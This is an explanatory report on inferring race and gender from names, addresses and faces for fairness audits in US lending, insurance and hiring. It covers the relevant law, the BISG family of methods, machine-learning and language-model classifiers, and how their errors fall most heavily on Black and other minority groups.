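# Inferred Race and Gender in Algorithmic Fairness: Classification Errors, Distorted Metrics and Adversarial Attacks

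## Why protected attributes are missing and what is used instead

Demographic inference means predicting a person's race or gender from other data, such as a name, address or photograph. Organisations use it when they want to know whether a decision, price or algorithm treats groups unequally but have no record of who belongs to which group.

Consumer lending in the United States is the standard example. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer finance, implements the ban through Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules* applies the ban to every dealing between lender and applicant, from the application procedure to the treatment of late payers. Yet the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally forbids lenders to ask about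 an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is home loans, where lenders must ask so that regulators can monitor the results. A bank can therefore use its records to compare Black and white mortgage applicants, but for car loans and credit cards it has to infer race from other information.

Race and sex are protected attributes here, meaning that the law or a fairness rule forbids unequal treatment based on them. A proxy is an inferred value used in place of a missing protected attribute. It may be a single label or a set of probabilities, one for each group.

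### Why the data are missing

The rule against asking exists because a loan officer who does not know an applicant's race cannot deliberately act on it. But without that information, the lender cannot easily find out whether its decisions unintentionally disadvantage some racial groups.

Regulation B allows lenders to ask about protected attributes in a few cases. Lenders to small businesses may, and sometimes must, ask about the race, ethnicity and sex of the principal owners. Any lender may also ask as part of a "self-test" of its own compliance, provided it tells applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that the law forbids it to hold an answer or a refusal against them. If the lender will infer missing answers from visual observation or surname, it must tell applicants that too.

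In Europe, a privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion or trade union membership, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of fairness methods for incomplete data.

In other cases, the obstacle is operational. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of US health plans, which could ask new members for their race and ethnicity but could not obtain this information from existing members.

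People also decline to answer. Wang and colleagues cite respondents who leave out their gender on health surveys because the question seems intrusive or irrelevant, and job applicants who withhold it in fields dominated by the other sex. The job applicants matter more for fairness work. If people hide an attribute because they expect discrimination, the records will be least complete where a check is most needed, and an analysis of those who did answer may miss the problem.

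### Three uses of a proxy

The simplest use of inferred attributes is to measure a disparity. A lender infers each past applicant's race, compares approval rates across groups and decides whether its model needs attention. In the United States, the usual tool for inferring race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines surname and place of residence into a probability for each racial group. A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name. Errors in the inferred race distort the measured disparity but do not directly change what happens to any applicant.

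A proxy can also be an input to an algorithm that enforces fairness. Fair re-ranking, for example, reorders a list of search results or job candidates so that each group appears in a set proportion near the top. The algorithm needs a group label for every item, and a wrong label can move a particular person up or down the list. Chen and colleagues note that US credit law lets regulators use imputed race to assess lending decisions but prohibits anyone from using it to make those decisions.

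The remaining use is in outside audits and enforcement actions. A regulator, journalist or academic who has a company's decisions but not its customers' race infers race, then publishes the result or uses it to prosecute. The calculation may be the same as in an internal check, but the stakes differ because the accused company has every reason to attack the method, and an error can make it pay millions of dollars too much or too little.

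### Groups, disparities and errors

In fairness work, a group is the set of people who share a value of a protected attribute. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 loan applicants in two groups, A and B. The software gives each applicant a hard label, meaning it assigns them to one group instead of estimating a probability for each group.

| True group | Applicants | Labelled A | Labelled B | Approved | Approved, of those who would repay | Approved, of those who would default |
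|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 760 | 40 | 560 | 510 of 600 | 50 of 200 |
| B | 200 | 80 | 120 | 100 | 90 of 120 | 10 of 80 |

Demographic disparity is the difference between two groups' rates of a favourable outcome. Chen and colleagues write it as δ = μ(a) − μ(b), where μ(a) and μ(b) are the average outcomes in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Here the lender approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B, so δ is 20 percentage points. The measure does not account for whether applicants could afford the loan.

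Equalized odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same for every group. In lending, the true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the lender approves, and the false positive rate is the share of people who would default that it approves. The lender in the table fails both requirements, because it approves 85% of those who would repay in group A but 75% in group B, and 25% of those who would default in group A but 12.5% in group B. Equalized odds is harder to check than demographic disparity, since a lender rarely learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

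The two "Labelled" columns form a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each true group, how many people the software assigned to each inferred group. It yields two error measures that this subject relies on throughout:

- **Recall** is the share of a true group that the software labels correctly. For group B it is 120 out of 200, or 60%.
- **Precision** is the share of people with a given label who truly belong to that group. For label B it is 120 out of 160, or 75%.

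Overall accuracy is 88%, but the software misses two in five members of group B. Precision also depends on group size. The software mislabels only 5% of group A, but A is four times as large as B, so those 40 people make up a quarter of everyone labelled B.

The "true" attribute usually means the race or gender people report for themselves. The perceived attribute, which an observer assigns, can differ, and it may be more relevant when the suspected discrimination is based on a person's face or name.

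### The Ally case

The best-known dispute over a regulator's use of a proxy concerns Ally, one of the largest US car lenders. Ally mostly dealt with borrowers through car dealers, who sent in their applications. Ally set a minimum interest rate based on the borrower's credit, and the dealer could then add a markup. None of the forms recorded race. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice alleged that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid higher markups than comparable white borrowers. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation to borrowers and an $18 million penalty.

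The government had inferred the borrowers' race with BISG. Further car-lending actions followed between 2014 and 2016, along with a long argument over the method, which *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) outlines. Critics doubted that guesses about race could justify such legal and financial consequences. They could also point to researchers' tests on mortgage data, where the lender does record race, in which BISG appeared to exaggerate the true disparities.

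The regulator had a strong practical argument for its position, because its own rules stopped lenders from collecting anything better. A proxy can misclassify individual borrowers and still give accurate group averages, provided its errors are unrelated to the outcome under study. If the white borrowers whom BISG mislabels as Black also pay unusually high markups, perhaps because they live in poorer neighbourhoods, the measured gap grows for a reason unrelated to race. When Chen and colleagues studied the question in 2019, nobody had explained why BISG overestimated the gap or whether it always would. Later evidence, which Xin and colleagues review, includes underestimates too. A court therefore could not correct a BISG figure by applying a fixed discount.

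In 2018 Congress cancelled a 2013 CFPB bulletin warning lenders that they could be liable for discriminatory dealer markups. The vote did not affect the use of BISG.

### How the rules stand in December 2026

The ban on asking US credit applicants about protected attributes remains, but the main federal reason for measuring disparities has largely gone. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that there is no disparate-impact liability under ECOA (*12 CFR Part 1002*). Under disparate-impact liability, a neutral policy can be unlawful if it harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks a sufficient business justification. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the rule took effect on July 21 and that the CFPB adopted it as proposed despite about 64,500 comments,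 most of them opposed.

Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and proxy statistics may still help to prove it. But a case like Ally's, which rested on the unequal results of a markup policy that applied to everyone, would now conflict with the agency's reading of the statute. The same rule removed one lawful source of race data. Lenders could previously ask about race to decide who qualified for a special purpose credit programme, which is meant for applicants whom ordinary lending serves poorly. They may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as a criterion for such programmes.

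The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued on October 29, 2026, asking the federal court in Massachusetts to stop the rule's changes. Rouzer (2026) describes the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the organisation representing the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts it as the second such suit.

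Small-business lending is the only area of federal credit law where new demographic data are coming. In May 2026 the CFPB cut back the collection rule, dropping loan prices, reasons for denial and the more detailed categories of race and ethnicity. The CFPB's notice requires lenders to comply from January 1, 2028. Because the data will not include prices, they cannot be used to repeat the Ally comparison for small firms.

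**Insurance in Colorado.** A Colorado General Assembly act, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), prohibits insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other attributes. To put it into practice the state's insurance regulator drafted a testing rule for life insurers in September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. The draft is unusually explicit. It would oblige insurers to estimate every applicant's race with BIFSG, in four categories (Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white), and then to work through these steps:

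1. Run a regression of approvals on estimated race, with optional controls for policy type, face amount, age, gender and tobacco use.
2. Stop if no group's approval rate differs from that of white applicants at the 5% significance level, or if the gap is under five percentage points.
3. Otherwise, fit a model of approvals on all the underwriting variables twice, once with estimated race and once without. If the coefficient on any outside data variable changes, treat that variable as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

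Premiums would go through a parallel test with a 5% threshold. The last step is strict if read literally, because adding race to a regression will shift, at least slightly, the coefficient of almost any variable correlated with it. The draft also does not allow for error in the BIFSG estimates.

Colorado had not adopted the testing rule by June 2026. Its life insurers must still run a governance programme for their models, and the state has extended that duty to car and health insurers, as Faegre Drinker explains in *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations*. On June 10, 2026, the state's Division of Insurance reissued a waiver that lets insurers leave quantitative tests out of their annual reports until it decides how the tests should be done, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

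**Insurance in New York.** New York's financial regulator allows insurers to infer protected status but does not prescribe a method. According to the law firm Katten's *NYDFS Releases Circular Letter on the Use of AI and Data*, the regulator's Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024 asks insurers to assess their pricing and underwriting for any protected class whose membership they can determine from their own data or reasonably infer with "accepted statistical methodologies". Insurers may infer protected status for the limited purpose of that assessment, according to Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7*.

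The final letter is milder than the proposal, which would have required insurers to show that their outside data did not act as a proxy for a protected class (here "proxy" means a pricing variable that tracks race, not an inferred label). Insurers must now assess whether the data correlate with a protected class and, if so, consider whether a legitimate business necessity requires the data, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024).

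**Hiring in New York City.** The city takes the opposite approach from the state. Its Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool without a bias audit, but they may not infer or impute applicants' demographic data, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The law firm Gibson Dunn also notes this ban in *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law*. Littler, an employment law firm, says an employer with too few self-reported answers should ask its independent auditor whether to use synthetic test data instead. This avoids mislabelling real applicants, but an audit on test data may reveal little about how the tool treated them.

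Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes a narrow exception to the GDPR's restrictions. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools, may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must also limit access and re-use, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They may not share the data with other parties. Sex is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive categories, so the exception matters mainly for race and ethnicity. It probably matters for inferred race too, since a label derived from a surname is itself information about someone's ethnic origin. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception beyond high-risk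 systems.

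## How names, addresses and faces are turned into race and gender labels

BISG, the method the government used against Ally, estimates a person's race from their surname and address. It relies on the fact that, in the United States, many surnames are more common in one racial group than in others, and people of different races tend to live in different places. For some people the surname is nearly enough. In the 2020 Census, 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic, according to the Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). Surnames such as Smith and Brown are much less useful because both Black and white Americans have them. BISG therefore adds the address, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence.

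### The BISG formula

For a person with surname s who lives in place g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σᵣ′ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, taken from a Census Bureau table of surnames by race. The newest table, released in April 2026, covers the 156,620 surnames held by at least 100 people in the 2020 Census, which account for about 90% of the population, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026). P(g | r) is the share of group r's national population that lives in place g, calculated from census population counts. The denominator adds up the same product for every group so that the probabilities sum to one.

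The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes how its staff estimated race and ethnicity from surnames and addresses. They cleaned each surname and looked it up in a table from the 2000 Census, which gave anyone named Smith a 73% probability of being white. For a compound such as Smith-Jones, they used Smith and tried Jones only if Smith was missing from the table. They then located each address on a map. They assigned each exact street address the racial mix of its census block group, a small neighbourhood unit, and each vaguer address that of its ZIP code. They excluded anyone whose address they could not match even to a ZIP code.

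Suppose that half the people with some surname are Black and half are white, and that one of them lives in a place g where P(g | Black) is five times P(g | white). The probability that this person is Black is 0.5 × 5 / (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.83. For someone with the same surname who lives where the ratio is reversed, the probability is 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5) = 0.17.

The ratio of five compares a place's share of the country's Black people with its share of the country's white people. White people make up 57.8% of the US population and Black people 12.1%, so a place where the first share is five times the second has roughly equal numbers of Black and white residents. A place with the reversed ratio has about 24 white residents for every Black one.

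### The independence assumption

The formula is exact only if surname and place are independent once race is known, that is, if P(g | r, s) = P(g | r). Among Black Americans, for example, people with different surnames must be equally likely to live in a given neighbourhood.

BISG assumes that surname and location are independent among people of the same race, which is often false. Relatives share surnames and may live near each other, as Xin and colleagues point out. Broad racial categories also cause problems. The census category "Asian" includes people of Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese descent, who tend to have different surnames and live in different places. If someone named Lee lives in a mostly Vietnamese neighbourhood, BISG raises the estimated probability that this person is Asian because many residents are, although few Vietnamese people are named Lee and many Black and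 white Americans are.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) measured the problem in the voter files of Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race. After accounting for chance, differences between counties explained at most 0.61% of the variation in names within a racial group. That is small, but comparing counties cannot detect relatives who cluster within one part of a county.

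*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a correction to BISG proposed by the statisticians Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman. They adjust BISG with counts of each surname in each place, taken from state voter files. The correction requires voter files that record race, which only some states have.

### First names and missing names

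BIFSG multiplies in one more term, P(f | r), the share of group r with first name f:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) P(f | r) P(g | r) / Σᵣ′ P(r′ | s) P(f | r′) P(g | r′)

If the person in the earlier example, whose probability of being Black was 0.17, has a first name three times as common among Black people as among white people, the probability rises to 0.5 × 3 × 1 / (0.5 × 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 × 5) = 0.38. First names help most in cases like this because Black Americans often share surnames with white Americans but more often have distinctive first names. Ioan Voicu, who introduced BIFSG in 2018, tested it on 279,000 mortgage applications. According to *STRATA* (Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor, 2025), the correlation between estimated and reported race rose from 0.82 under BISG to 0.84 under BIFSG, and from 0.71 to 0.75 for Black applicants.

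BIFSG also relies on the stronger assumption that first name, surname and place are all independent within a racial group. Asian American names violate this assumption, since Chinese first names go with Chinese surnames.

Until this year there was no recent official table of first names by race, so analysts relied on a list drawn from about 2.7 million mortgage records. The 2020 Census release included 53,616 first names, which cover 91% of the population.

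The 2020 Census recorded 7.8 million different surnames, Newsday reported in April 2026. The published table omits about 98% of them, but only a tenth of people have an omitted surname. The CFPB dropped those people from its analysis. Most BISG software keeps them and uses the national racial mix in place of P(r | s). The surname term then cancels out of the formula, so the prediction is just the racial make-up of the neighbourhood.

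In a sample of two million voters from Florida and North Carolina, Dasanaike and Imai found that 12% had surnames that were not in the surname table. About 31% of those voters were Hispanic, compared with 10% of voters whose surnames were listed.

The researchers' own method, eBISG, estimates P(r | s) from spelling, but only for surnames missing from the census table. A text-embedding model converts each name into 1,024 numbers, so that names of similar form or origin get similar numbers. A neural network then learns from the census table how those numbers relate to race. The best-performing version used first, middle and last names together, and the researchers trained it on voter files from four other Southern states.

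### Models that learn from spelling

Neural networks can also replace the name tables. The best-known example is ethnicolr, a free software package by Sood and Laohaprapanon, described in *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name* (2018). It cuts a name into overlapping two-letter pieces, so Smith becomes Sm, mi, it and th. A recurrent network, which processes the pieces in order and carries information forward from one to the next, then estimates the probability that the person is Asian, Hispanic, Black or white.

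Sood and Laohaprapanon trained the software on the records of about 13 million Florida voters. They removed multiracial and Native American voters because there were too few of them, so the software cannot assign anyone to those groups. Adding first names raised recall from 81% to 84% on average and from 21% to 43% for Black voters.

They also conceded that when a table exists, no model can beat it for the names it contains. If the census shows the racial mix of everyone named Smith, that mix is the best available guess for a Smith. A spelling model is useful for rare names, and for combinations of first and last name that no agency publishes.

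*raceBERT* (2021) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, and trained it on the same Florida data. It outscored ethnicolr for every racial group on Florida voters left out of the training data. But when Chalavadi and colleagues tried it on a million other records, its accuracy was about 80%, below that of their own recurrent network, and they abandoned it.

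Names in Florida differ from those in the country as a whole, so *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (Li, 2023) trains pyethnicity on 2023 voter data from all 50 states. The model takes a name one letter at a time, with each letter replaced by its position in the alphabet. For example, "smith" becomes 19, 13, 9, 20, 8, followed by zeros up to a length of 30. The model returns a probability for each of the same four groups, which Li then combines with location using Bayes' rule, as in BISG.

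Few states record race at voter registration, so to get this wider coverage Li filled the gaps with an ethnicity field from the data vendor, L2, counting German or Irish as white and Chinese or Indian as Asian. At most about 16% of the roughly 158 million labels were people's own answers, so the model learned the vendor's coding at least as much as voters' descriptions of themselves.

Li also cut the training data to make the groups equal in size, so that the network would not predict "white" most of the time. The resulting network treats the four groups as equally common, whereas BISG's first term reflects their real sizes. Li's location step does not adjust for those real sizes, which probably explains why the model found 85% of the Black business owners in a test sample, but only 66% of the people it labelled Black were Black.

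Another service, NamePrism, relies on the fact that people often correspond with others of the same background. Its developers analysed email contact lists and positioned names so that those occurring together were close to each other, then used the positions to predict ethnicity.

### Gender from names, race and gender from faces

Looking up a first name is usually enough to infer gender. Genderize, a commercial service, takes a first name and returns male or female. In 2021 its database held about 114.5 million names from 242 countries and territories, but the company did not disclose their source (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021, *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*). The CFPB inferred gender from Social Security records of baby names.

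Most first names are almost entirely male or almost entirely female in the 2020 Census. A few common ones, including Harley, Emerson and Quinn, are split almost evenly, so a lookup is wrong for about half of the people who have them. A lookup that returns only two values also can't represent anyone who is neither male nor female.

Face classifiers infer race and gender from a photograph, without a name. Ghosh and colleagues used one, a public version of Facebook's DeepFace, and measured its errors on FairFace, a set of 108,501 face images. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) assembled FairFace because earlier collections contained mostly white faces.

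Most of the FairFace images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo sorted them into seven groups: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They considered using skin colour instead, which a computer can measure without human judgement, but it varies with lighting and does not separate, for example, East Asian from white faces. They then trained ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, to predict race, gender and age group from a cropped face.

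FairFace's race labels come from crowd workers, not from the people in the photographs. Three workers judged each picture, and a label stood if two of them agreed. If all three disagreed, three more workers judged the picture, and the researchers discarded it if the second group disagreed too. A classifier trained on FairFace therefore predicts the race that strangers would perceive. Because the dataset excludes faces on which the workers could not agree, the classifier's accuracy on the remaining ones probably overstates how well it would do on everyone.

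The categories also differ from those in the name tables. BISG counts anyone who reports Hispanic origin as Hispanic, whatever their race, while FairFace labels people as Latino based on how their faces look. An auditor who switched from names to photographs would change the definition of the group as well as the method of inference.

### Language models as classifiers

Researchers can ask a language model to infer ethnicity from a name, because its training text includes many names alongside nationalities and religions. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave six models a name and a county and told them to return one category from a list. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek v3.2 and two versions of GLM-4.7, and none received any training for the task.

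The test used 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Gemini was the most accurate, at 83.8% in Florida and 83.5% in North Carolina. BISG reached 68.2% and 68.9%. The weakest model, GLM-4.7-Flash, did worse than BISG in Florida.

The gap between Gemini and BISG overstates Gemini's advantage. BISG had only surnames and county-level data, whereas the CFPB's version uses much smaller areas. When Gemini was also run without first names, its Florida score fell to 76.0%, so first names account for half of its lead there. A balanced sample also lowers BISG's score, because BISG does best on white people. Dasanaike's headline figure of 84.7% comes from a subsample of 300 Florida voters, on which BISG scored 79.8%.

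Memorisation of the voter files is unlikely to explain much of the result, because Gemini did equally well in North Carolina, whose file is freely available online, and in Florida, whose file has to be requested.

The main advantage of language models is that they work where no census table exists. Gemini correctly identified the religious sect of 64.3% of a sample of Lebanese voters, choosing among seven sects. It also correctly distinguished Scheduled Caste from Scheduled Tribe members of India's parliament in 129 of 130 cases, though these are public figures who may appear in its training data. The method fails where names carry few markers of the group, and Gemini identified only 12% of Lebanon's Roman Catholics.

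The approach's accuracy on a Florida subsample ranged from 75.7% to 81.3% depending on the wording of the prompt. A company can also change or withdraw its model at any time, and a model may refuse to guess a person's race. To avoid sending names to an outside company, Dasanaike used 1,200 of Gemini's answers to train a much smaller model that runs on an ordinary computer. Its accuracy on a small Florida test set was 79.7%, compared with 76.2% for BISG.

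### STRATA

The company aequumAI built STRATA to improve on BISG with data that a lender already has. STRATA uses the letters of the full name and 13 public census figures on the neighbourhood's racial mix, income and population. Among competing methods, the Zest Race Predictor uses about 200 neighbourhood variables, and a correction by Lisa Argyle and Michael Barber needs facts, such as party registration, that appear in voter files but not in loan files.

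BISG multiplies the name and place terms according to a fixed rule. STRATA instead learns from examples how the two interact, so in principle it can avoid treating every resident of a rich white neighbourhood as probably white. A recurrent network makes the first estimate, and a set of decision trees corrects it. Chalavadi and colleagues trained the system on nearly 19 million voters from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina and about 700,000 small-business borrowers from the Paycheck Protection Program, the US pandemic loan scheme.

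On 981,288 voters held back from training, STRATA was 88.8% accurate, compared with 82.3% for BISG. STRATA labelled 17.8% of non-white people as white, and BISG labelled 28.0%. An earlier version of the paper gave the 28.0% figure as 41.8%, which the researchers retracted because it came from a different experiment. BISG's results cover only the 90% of voters for whom the software returned an answer.

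Most of the improvement comes from the network, which scored 88.5% before the decision trees were added. The test voters came from the same three states as the training voters, which favours STRATA. STRATA did almost as well, at 88.5%, on borrowers from all 50 states, though its training data included other borrowers from the same scheme. Its makers recommend it for estimates about whole populations and warn against using it for decisions about individuals.

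### BISG without a name table

Few countries publish surnames by race, and even the US tables do not separate some groups, such as Chinese and Japanese Americans. Chasalow and colleagues designed ℓBISG for these cases. It replaces the surname table with a list of typical names for each group, which a language model can write.

Gemini's list of Asian surnames includes Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. ℓBISG therefore uses the lists only to sort names of a similar type into clusters, and uses geography to infer which racial groups the clusters belong to.

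As an example with invented numbers, suppose group A makes up 80% of one town and 20% of another, and 26% of people in the first town and 14% in the second have names from a certain cluster. Let x be the share of group A with such names and y the share of everyone else with them. Then 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.26 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.14, which gives x = 0.3 and y = 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone with a name from that cluster belongs to group A is 0.24 / 0.26, or 0.92, in the first town and 0.06 / 0.14, or 0.43, in the second. The real method solves the same kind of equations by regression over thousands of places and clusters.

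With lists from Gemini, ℓBISG nearly matched standard BISG for white voters in Florida and North Carolina and for Hispanic voters in Florida. It did worse for Black and Asian voters, for whom Gemini's lists were poorer. Only 17% of Florida voters with a surname on Gemini's Asian list were Asian, compared with 64% for a list drawn from census data.

The method is less reliable without figures for where each group lives, because it must then estimate them from the name lists, assuming that nobody outside a group has a name on its list. When the researchers tried this on the 1900 US census, only 19% of the people with a surname on the Chinese list were Chinese.

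### From probabilities to a label

BISG and most of its successors return probabilities, but many analyses need each person to be in one group. One common rule assigns everyone to their most probable group. Another assigns a group only if its probability passes a threshold, often 80%, which is the default in Marquis' *BISG Proxy*, a compliance tool for lenders. Analysts can also use the probabilities directly, as the CFPB appears to have done.

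The method used to turn probabilities into race labels changes how many people are counted in each group. Suppose three applicants, each either Black or white, have probabilities of being Black of 0.83, 0.60 and 0.17. Adding the probabilities gives 1.6 Black applicants. Labeling each applicant with their most probable race gives two. Requiring a probability of at least 80% gives one Black applicant and one white applicant, and excludes the third from the analysis.

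These rounding errors do not cancel out, even across millions of people. Because most people in the United States are white, white is the most probable label in most uncertain cases, and the most-probable rule labels all of those people white. When Chasalow and colleagues applied the rule to Florida voters, it overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

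A threshold avoids the most doubtful labels by discarding people, but not at random. For the surname whose holders are half Black and half white, a probability of 0.8 requires a place where P(g | Black) is at least four times P(g | white), or the reverse. At national population sizes, that means at least 84 Black residents for every 100 white ones, or no more than five. Anyone with that surname who lives in a place between those two ratios gets no label. Those who remain come from the most segregated neighbourhoods, so the lender's comparison of Black and white borrowers leaves out people with shared surnames who live in mixed ones.

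## Which groups are misclassified most, and why

BISG and similar tools make most of their mistakes on minority groups, and the most common mistake is to label someone from a minority as white. North Carolina is a good place to test these tools because voters there report their own race when they register. Xin and colleagues ran BIFSG on 1.85 million voters in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters, gave each person the most probable label, and compared it with the person's own answer.

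| Voter's own answer | Voters | Labelled white | Labelled Black | Labelled Hispanic | Labelled Asian | Labelled other | Recall | Precision of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 1,126,267 | 82,036 | 15,313 | 1,815 | 12,737 | 91.0% | 86.1% |
| Black | 433,825 | 140,072 | 280,480 | 2,765 | 448 | 10,060 | 64.7% | 73.9% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 12,409 | 3,983 | 74,506 | 380 | 2,496 | 79.5% | 74.0% |
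| Asian | 31,452 | 6,533 | 1,836 | 1,087 | 17,907 | 4,089 | 56.9% | 66.7% |
| Other | 54,639 | 22,671 | 11,346 | 6,997 | 6,298 | 7,327 | 13.4% | 20.0% |

BIFSG classified 81% of voters correctly, but it labelled 32.3% of Black voters white and only 6.6% of white voters Black. As a result, it undercounted Black voters by 12% and overcounted white voters by 6%.

Xin and colleagues write that BIFSG classified Black voters with "relatively high accuracy", at 73.9%. That figure is precision, the share of people labelled Black who were Black. More than a fifth of the people labelled Black were white. Recall, the share of Black voters who were labelled Black, was nine points lower than precision.

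### Why close calls go to the majority

Some of these errors come from labelling each person with their most probable race, a rule that also inflated the white share of Florida voters. They occur even when the probabilities are accurate. Suppose 100 people each have an accurately estimated 40% probability of being Black and 60% probability of being white. About 40 of them are Black, but the rule labels all 100 white. No other way of labelling them would be right more often on average.

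Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* that this can happen even when the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 40% of the people given a 40% chance of being Black are Black. The size of the distortion depends on how uncertain the model is. If names and addresses carried no information about race, everyone would get the label of the largest group, and if they identified everyone's race perfectly, the total for each group would be correct.

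The researchers then examined a commercial file of US voters from TargetSmart, which labels each voter with the most probable race. In North Carolina, the file had 28.2% fewer Black voters than reported being Black. TargetSmart's probabilities were too low, which accounted for 16.3 percentage points of the shortfall, and the labelling rule added the other 11.9. For Asian voters, the probabilities were 10.8% too high, but the labelling rule still produced a 20.1% undercount.

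The rule does not always favour white people. It inflated the Asian count in Hawaii, where the largest group is Asian, and the Black count in Washington, DC. In North Carolina, an 80% threshold left 32.1% of voters without a label and made the undercount of Black voters worse.

Dong and colleagues also tried choosing everyone's labels together, so that the number of people assigned to each group matched the sum of the predicted probabilities for that group. This lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1% and removed the part of the undercount that came from the labeling rule, but not the part that came from the probabilities.

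### Neighbourhood and income

In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2023) ran BISG on the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, using each voter's surname, party and census tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people). BISG misclassified about a third of Black voters in each state.

BISG misclassified Black voters more often in richer tracts. Its error rate for them was close to half where the median income was between $50,000 and $60,000, and it misclassified nearly all of them in the wealthiest tracts. White voters showed the opposite pattern, with the most errors in the poorest tracts. The error rate for Hispanic voters rose modestly with income, and the rate for Asian voters was around 50% at every income level.

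Argyle and Barber argue that BISG fails for "local minorities", people whose race differs from most of their neighbours'. When Black and white people share a surname, the label depends on the address. In the earlier example of a shared surname in a mostly white place, everyone there with that surname had a 17% probability of being Black, so BISG would label every Black person among them white. Wealthy American neighbourhoods are mostly white, which is why the errors vary with income. Hispanic and Asian surnames are more distinctive, so the address matters less.

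The North Carolina data fit this account. Xin and colleagues found that BIFSG undercounted Black voters by an average of 541 per ZIP code. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond its proportional share, the number of Black labels rose by about 22 relative to the true count. The paper's formula defines the error with the opposite sign, but its published averages match the table above only with the sign used here. BIFSG therefore assigned too many Black labels in some heavily Black ZIP codes and too few in the mostly white ones.

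The errors shrink the group labelled Black and remove better-off members from it, so comparing incomes or loan terms between the labelled groups does not accurately show the differences between the actual groups.

Argyle and Barber tried to correct this with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It adjusts BISG's probabilities using facts about the voter and the neighbourhood, and they set it to give extra weight to small groups. They trained it in Florida and tested it in North Carolina. The misclassification rate fell from 34.1% to 27.1% for Black voters but rose from 6.9% to 8.3% for white voters.

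### Shared, rare and missing names

Black and white Americans share surnames largely because of slavery. Enslavers imposed names on the people they held, and families split by sale often kept those names in the hope of finding each other, according to *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022). A few surnames are distinctively Black, such as Washington; 91.6% of people with that name in the 2010 Census were Black. Distinctively Black first names became popular only after the 1960s, so they help more in inferring the race of younger people.

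Kozlowski and colleagues tested the effect of a threshold under these conditions by inferring the race of 1.6 million US authors of scientific papers from first names, surnames or both. The study did not use addresses, so it was not a test of BISG, though some later papers cite it as one. With a 90% threshold, every version they tried severely under-represented Black authors, and most over-represented white ones. They measured this against the sum of the surname probabilities, which is also an estimate, so the true size of the undercount is unknown.

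The researchers also looked up 300 of the authors online and judged their race from photographs, CVs and memberships. "Asian" labels were reliable even at probabilities of 70% to 79%. Many "Black" labels in that range were wrong or impossible to confirm, and they became reliable only above 90%. A single cut-off can therefore be reliable for one group but not another.

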